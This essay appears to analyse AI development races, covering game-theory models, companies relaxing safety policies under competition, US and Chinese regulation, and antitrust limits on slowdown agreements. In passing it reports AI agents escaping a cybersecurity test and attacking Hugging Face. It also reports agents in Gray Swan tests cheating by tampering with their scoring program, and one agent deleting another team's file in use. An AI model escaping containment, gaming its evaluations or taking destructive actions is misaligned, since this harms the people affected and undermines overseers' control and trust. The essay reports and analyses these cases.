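*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. It links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's behaviour. The finding is only suggestive because the race was short, the risks fell only on the player who took them, and the analysis was exploratory.

China fits the description of a capable laggard quite well, since its models trail American ones by months and its developers are still trying to catch up. If the theory applies, slowing China down a little could make it less careful, while slowing it down a lot could persuade it to give up. I would not base a policy on being able to tell those two cases apart. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better than changing the size of the gap between the two countries, since more enmity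 never reduces the risk in their model.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

A simpler way to study the problem is to give two developers, A and B, a choice between care and haste. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by hurrying, whatever B does. If B takes care, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. B is in the same position, so both hurry and get 2, although each would get 3 if both took care.

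Now suppose that hurrying alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster that hurts it too:

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A hurries | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by copying B. If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 2.5 by hurrying. If B hurries, A still gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both take care and one where both hurry, which makes it a stag hunt.

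In the stag hunt, if A thinks B will take care with probability *p*, care is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and haste is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Care is better if *p* is above two thirds. Inspections that let each developer see what the other is doing could therefore create enough trust to solve the problem without any punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone don't make developers careful, because a developer that knows its rival is careful still gains by hurrying. It must also expect a penalty for hurrying. If inspectors catch a hasty developer with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*, being careful is the better choice once *q* × *F* is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of violations, but if they catch only one in ten, the penalty must be greater than 10.

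Researchers disagree about which model from game theory describes the AI race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that it is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that accelerates while others hold back might capture the whole market. That seems too strong for today's market, where companies in second place also earn money. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), if the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But if they can't monitor one another well, each may keep going in the hope that the other gives up first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

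If only one of the US and Chinese governments thinks advanced AI is very dangerous, that government sees a stag hunt and the other sees a prisoner's dilemma. The first would be careful if its rival were, but it can't expect that. Convincing evidence of the danger could then do more for cooperation than a promise to be careful.

### Do the assumptions fit AI?

Some safety work makes a product better, although *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all of it slows a team down. A company that stops its coding agent from deleting customers' files will probably sell more, so competition encourages that work. Competition conflicts more with safety work that benefits people who aren't customers. If a developer filters out requests that would help criminals, it may annoy legitimate users whose requests are blocked by mistake, and most of the people it protects never pay it anything. More competition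 could therefore make AI products more reliable for their users while increasing the danger to everyone else.

Assuming that one winner takes everything also overstates the danger of competition in most AI markets. Gan (2026) tests this assumption in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three developers that choose how much computing power to devote to capability research. In the starting scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 49% if arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning only half as much, and to 12% if it doesn't improve them at all. These figures illustrate how much the risk in the model depends on the prize and are not forecasts.

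AI development also goes on for many rounds, so a developer that hurries today may face a less careful rival tomorrow. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each developer takes care until the other hurries, and then hurries forever. A developer that hurries first gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, while continued care would earn 3 each time. If δ is how much it values the next round compared with this one, care pays when

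3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ

which means that δ must be at least one half.

Secrecy makes mutual care harder to sustain. If a developer can hurry for *k* rounds before its rival notices, care is the better choice only when δ^*k* is at least one half. At δ = 0.8, developers can sustain care if hurrying stays hidden for three rounds, but not four. Care also breaks down if a developer thinks the next model will end the race, because it then has no later punishment to fear.

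In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a fuller version in which two companies can change their pace of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the best model gets ahead of it. Suppose each company's profits would grow by 10% a year if both developed at full speed, but safety research can keep up with only half that speed. Racing then adds five percentage points to annual profit growth. If it also adds a steady disaster risk of more than 5% a year, both companies would earn more by slowing to the pace of safety research.

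The companies still might not slow down. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable result of this kind. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high enough, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less speed. Hidden models make pacing harder to sustain because a company can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it.

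Finally, many of these models treat the United States and China as single players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does too, although it notes that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. This matters for safety because a company that wants to stay first can delay only by as long as its lead over its closest rival. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of China but two weeks ahead of another American company. Acting alone, it can spend two weeks on extra testing and still be first. A rule that delayed all American developers equally could give each of them almost six months for testing without letting a Chinese company overtake the leader.

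Export controls can lengthen a six-month American lead over China, but not one American company's two-week lead over another. When a government cites China as the reason not to slow its companies down, the pressure may actually come from competition among those companies, at least for delays shorter than the national lead. The argument about China is much stronger if Chinese developers are only days behind.

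### What fewer racers would mean

Gan's model also shows how the number of developers can affect safety. It follows them from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard, the sum of the monthly disaster rates, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

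Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly cost of waiting. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger. As *N* grows, that share shrinks and the developer has more rivals from which to take the prize. With three developers, the minimum is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If all three had to follow one rule, nobody could gain a head start and the minimum would be 0.25%.

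| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Months from start to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The table is based on the assumption that an extra developer doesn't add to the industry's total danger if everyone keeps the same pace. If each developer does add danger, they may race less hard as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five developers. The common rule has a much larger effect than removing a competitor. One developer's restraint achieves much less, because its rivals only partly slow down.

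Requiring more safety work also helps less when developers respond by doing more capability research. In Gan's model, when every developer's share of computing power for safety rises from 5% to 25%, the three racing developers raise their share for capability research from 50% to 75%. This leaves no computing power for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

The number of developers can affect safety even without a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that when developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. Outside reviewers could reduce that risk without reducing the number of companies, provided they didn't all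 make the same mistake.

Mergers that leave the same number of teams can have very different effects on safety, depending on who merges. One example in the *Racing to the Precipice* model has three teams with capabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity at 0.5. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 1, their lead grows to 0.4 and safety rises to 0.8. If the bottom two merge and reach a capability of 1, they draw level with the leader and safety falls to zero. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be easier to defend on these grounds than one that created a stronger challenger, which is nearly the opposite of how antitrust authorities usually think.

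Open publication is a way to slow the race without reducing the number of developers. In Gan's model, if all developers published every capability finding at once, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Chinese open-weight models fall well short of this, because developers release them after a delay and can keep their research methods private. Publication would also have to reach every competitor, but the United States is trying to keep frontier technology from China. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more limited bargain in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a deal makes losing less harmful, which has a similar effect to reducing enmity.

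A single developer would have nobody to race, but it could still be careless with other people's safety, because its own losses from a disaster would be smaller than everyone's losses combined. The public would also have fewer independent experts to check its claims. The developer would have a great deal of power, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help somebody establish a dictatorship in the United States. None of the race models includes that danger, so they can make a monopoly look safer than it is.

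## What companies and governments have done under competitive pressure

Race models predict that developers with close rivals will take less care. It is hard to tell whether real developers have done so, because a company that cuts a test short rarely gives competition as the reason. The best evidence is a company's own statement that it weakened a safeguard because of its rivals. A cut in testing soon after a rival's launch is weaker evidence. A cut that only coincides with a competitive year proves little, since better tests or smaller budgets could also explain it.

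### What safety policies say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish policies that call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous but allow the companies to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, writing that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The adjustment must also not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

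That last condition could still let the total risk grow substantially if several developers relied on it. For example, if one poorly guarded model created a 10% chance of severe harm and a similar one from OpenAI would raise it to 11%, OpenAI could argue that the increase was not meaningful. If five more developers each added a percentage point and argued the same, the chance would reach 16%. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and noted that the same update made testing for political disinformation voluntary.

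GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Commenters in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagreed about whether that meant pausing even if nobody else did. A footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

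In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, the company argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

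The policy now makes some promises depend on competitors. Those about delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly ones that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or help double the pace of AI progress:

| Competitors' position | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case for safety, as long as it has a significant lead |
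| All that have one, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay if necessary |
| One is close behind with weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

Race models suggest that the case in the bottom row is the most dangerous. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the policy doesn't cover, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't rely on that.

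Anthropic's change is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety promise, because the company gives competition as the reason. The change does not prove that Anthropic became less careful. The company wrote that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", yet *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for giving up hard commitments but thinks it more honest to drop a promise openly than to break it silently later.

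### Shorter tests and late reports

Google clearly changed course after a rival's move when it released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. It had held back an earlier chatbot. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tried Bard before its release called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager responsible for AI governance overruled her team's warning that it wasn't ready. The manager said that the decision was not hers alone and that senior managers had approved a limited, experimental launch. If Google held back the earlier chatbot for commercial reasons, it was less cautious before ChatGPT than this comparison suggests.

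OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week. In a later lawsuit, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that Sam Altman had brought the launch forward to beat Google. The timing is consistent with that allegation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

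In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing, which suggests that a few days could be too short. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a process that combines automated tests with deeper reviews. Automation explains part of the cut, but automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of.

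Some companies have also released models before publishing a safety report, or without a separate one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a report in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report and said the model was not at the frontier. All three companies were in a close race, but none said that competition was the reason, so these cases show only that the late or missing reports coincided with the race.

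In a similar coincidence, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. After the change, made on 14 May 2025, the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said the risks did not justify protection against such insiders. The change may have made the launch easier, but no evidence links it to a competitor.

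OpenAI has recently tightened some of its safeguards. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that its next model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected systems by itself. The company responded by tightening security for its research and increasing its monitoring of its models' written reasoning, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This is a substantial use of computing power for a company that is competing for as many chips as it can get.

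The same summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily tell whether moving safety staff around a company makes it less careful.

### Chinese developers' commitments and tests

Chinese developers have also made safety promises, but they have published less about how they keep them. Z.ai signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024 and promised to publish a safety framework by the following February, but it missed that deadline. In December 2024, more than a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing, data security and transparency.

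In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai failing grades for safety. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. The grades relied heavily on what companies publish, so they may be too low for companies that report to regulators instead. That September DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* and rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

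Some of the most detailed Chinese AI safety testing comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not one of the main commercial competitors. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the laboratory tested whether models would copy themselves to other computers and how agents changed as they expanded their own memory and tools.

A price war could leave Chinese developers with less money for testing, but nobody has shown that it did. The differences may also come from smaller safety teams, less pressure from customers or Chinese rules that require different tests.

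### Rivals under similar pressure behave differently

Companies in the same AI race have produced models that differ greatly in safety, according to tests by the American security company Gray Swan. This suggests that competitive pressure does not largely determine how safe models are. Gray Swan's researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated, for example by tampering with the program that scored them. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

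The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
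| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Several | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |

OpenAI and Anthropic are among each other's closest rivals, yet their newest models cheated least. The differences among Google's own models are even harder to attribute to competition. Its best and worst models are 55 percentage points apart, while its best model is only seven points from OpenAI's. Newer models may have had better training, or Google may have put less work into its cheaper Flash models.

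The developer's country doesn't explain the results either. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot did badly, but so did one from the American company Nvidia, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both American and closed, did worse than all of them.

Small differences in the table mean little because Claude Opus 5.5's margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also changes from test to test. Google's newest models were among the best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

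Competition may still have affected these results, since all the companies might have done better with more time. But the results show that a company's choices in training make a large difference even when its rivals are close.

### When safety helps a company compete

Customers also notice cheating, so competition gives developers a reason to fix it. Suppose a business gives an agent 10,000 tasks, 100 of which offer a chance to cheat, and each act of cheating costs the business $500. Cheating would cost the business about $400 at Astra's rate of 0.8% and about $25,450 at Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9%. The business should therefore be willing to pay up to $2.50 more per task for Astra. Independent tests strengthen developers' incentive by showing buyers which agents cheat less.

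Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Work to prevent cheating, which customers pay for, could therefore also protect the public from larger dangers.

Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, but developers have built them. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get around these safeguards succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. Reputation may be one motive, since a company whose model helped a terrorist could lose customers and prompt regulation.

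Lawsuits and legislation can give AI companies a reason to adopt safeguards when the market doesn't. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after a teenager's parents sued the company. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union has its own rules. OpenAI has published a document explaining how it complies with both. Such laws also limit how far a company can relax its safeguards when a rival does.

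### How politicians and companies use China to oppose regulation

Governments can cut corners by removing rules or declining to write them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. President Trump described AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

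In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, and they also wanted to spare companies from 50 different sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to one to remove the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows companies down a lot, and moving faster makes the country safer. His evidence that leads don't last includes the gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2%. Those percentages mean little, but the lag of several months between the models also supports his point.

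His evidence on the cost of regulation comes mostly from environmental rules. A review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. AI might be different because its leads are so short. A rule that required 30 days of testing before each release would shorten a six-month lead to five months. But the lead would not shrink by another month with each model if developers could work on the next one during testing.

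His third objection is that weaker rules could also help America's adversaries, for example by making it easier to misuse American models for propaganda or biological weapons. Some rules would prevent more of this misuse than others, and an adversary with good models of its own may not need American ones.

AI companies and investors have funded groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. A political group that opposed strict state regulation started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

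Safety advocates have nevertheless criticised Anthropic's own lobbying. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that in October 2026 they said a bill the company had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company agreed to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft would have overridden a great deal of state law. A company can want one national rule for many reasons, so the draft is poor evidence that competition changed Anthropic's position.

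American policy has moved towards more oversight in some ways and less in others. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't read it to check whether it gives officials any power to delay a release.

Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to assess its security and register many services with the government before launch. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite these rules, which is evidence against the claim that any binding rule means losing the race.

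The comparison is limited because Chinese rules deal mainly with political content, privacy and discrimination, while many American proposals concern cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A model can pass every Chinese test on political content and still help a hacker. The Chinese government also worries about its companies' competitiveness, as it showed when it softened the 2023 rules.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

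Governments can also press a company to loosen its ethical limits. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon refused, and in late February the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained similar limits, but critics doubted that the wording made them enforceable. He later admitted the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance.

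Courts have disagreed about the government's actions against Anthropic. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

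The dispute shows how competition can make it expensive for a company to keep an ethical limit, because a customer with several suppliers can punish one that refuses and buy from another. But Anthropic did not give in, and it benefited somewhat from the public reaction, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days. A government contractor with no consumer business would have had less to gain from refusing.

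### What AI experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or countries rush AI into use and release unsafe systems.

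Experts rated the severity of race pressure at 3.49 out of five, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as they were. They estimated that practical, affordable precautions would reduce this to about 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. The experts may think race pressure is relatively easy to reduce, but the fall may also be large because the initial estimate was higher.

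These opinions about the future don't show that competition has already caused harm. The definition of catastrophe is also broad, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts even if nobody dies. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, and competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. It may have ranked lower partly because a race is easier to see as a cause of disasters than as a disaster.

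## Agreements to slow down, and the obstacles from antitrust law and China

If developers hurry mainly because their rivals do, they could all take more care by slowing down together. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers, and an agreement to slow down may break antitrust law. Even a legal agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead. American developers faced all of these problems in the autumn of 2026.

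### The proposals of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted that neither company was acting responsibly. The post drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown for two reasons (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet.

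He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models do show those dangers, so he thought that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training. His plan had three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
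- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

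President Trump's circle was much less welcoming. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, over government approval of models before release. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. A developer with $50 billion in assets that causes $200 billion of damage can compensate its victims for only a quarter of their losses.

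Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). On 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" the technology and had six companies sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning it cannot be enforced in court. Under the accord, the companies' safety work should face four levels of checks, including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision.

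The accord therefore resembles the first step of Amodei's plan but not the second. Basu summarises its message to the companies as "press ahead", and it allows for stricter rules only through a vague mention of future laws. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Amodei signed too, but called the accord only "a start".

### What makes an agreement illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anyone who sues under it must prove that the companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably harmed competition. Customers seeking compensation must also show that the lost competition cost them money.

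Companies can legally copy one another if they don't agree to do so. If Google sees OpenAI delay a model and decides by itself to delay its own, it breaks no law, even though customers wait as long as they would under a secret deal. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an agreement, not just to similar behaviour. But an agreement can be illegal even if it is unwritten and public.

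Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason". The plaintiffs must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show its benefits, and the plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same ones. An agreement to use a shared test for whether models help people make biological weapons would probably be legal under this rule. An agreement among competitors not to train better models before a set date would be much harder to defend, because its purpose is to hold back improvements that customers want.

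Antitrust law may prohibit an agreement among AI developers to slow down, even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held, in effect, that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who defended a slowdown by saying that racing makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

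The Justice Department has also challenged an alleged agreement to delay a technology. In 1969 it accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled without admitting it. AI might endanger the public, unlike the equipment the carmakers allegedly delayed. That difference matters a great deal for policy, but after the engineers' case it is uncertain how much it would help AI developers in court.

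### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want three times their losses, an order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial. They claim the agreement harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

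As Stan explains, the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They don't claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

The plaintiffs' most useful fact is Lehane's statement, because it shows that three of the companies had been working together. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs would need to show what each company promised, such as how much it would slow down and when it would start. Amodei's essay sets no such terms for rival companies and says that some coordination would need the government's help. Companies also have a constitutional right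 to ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

Proving a loss may be just as hard. OpenAI presented a long list of new products 11 days after the lawsuit began, so its subscribers would need evidence that they would have had better ones without the alleged agreement.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. If 10 million subscribers each proved a loss of $2 a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after tripling. Amodei has said that certain safety talks would need a waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If courts accept that reasoning, a company could weaken its defence just by asking whether a safety plan is legal.

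The case is less than three months old. Such lawsuits usually face their first serious test when the companies ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to an illegal agreement.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei's essay had suggested a narrower waiver for certain conversations about safety.

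In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety agreements needed special protection. According to its report, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would help. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Another thought the companies had already shown they could not be trusted with the problem, and wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance.

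The guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described to it. One expert added that the department would have to answer quickly. A reply that took six months would be of little use to companies that release new models every few months.

A letter would not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit, though, because it states only what the department intends to do and doesn't stop customers from suing. An exemption passed by Congress could prevent such a suit, as could a law requiring every developer to run the same tests or wait the same number of days, because companies obeying that law would not need to agree with one another. The letter, which the experts prefer, is the easiest option to withdraw if it goes wrong, but it gives companies the least protection.

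Existing law may allow more cooperation on safety than the companies suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several routes already offer some protection for joint safety work. For instance, companies that register a joint research project with the government risk paying only their customers' actual losses, rather than three times that amount, if they lose an antitrust suit. But Congress did not write that rule for companies that agree to do less research.

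American enforcers have not ruled out cooperation. One senior official said they needed to hear more about the companies' plans before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Could a safety pact protect the leaders?

If leading companies agreed to slow down together, they would save money on research and have less reason to fear losing customers. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

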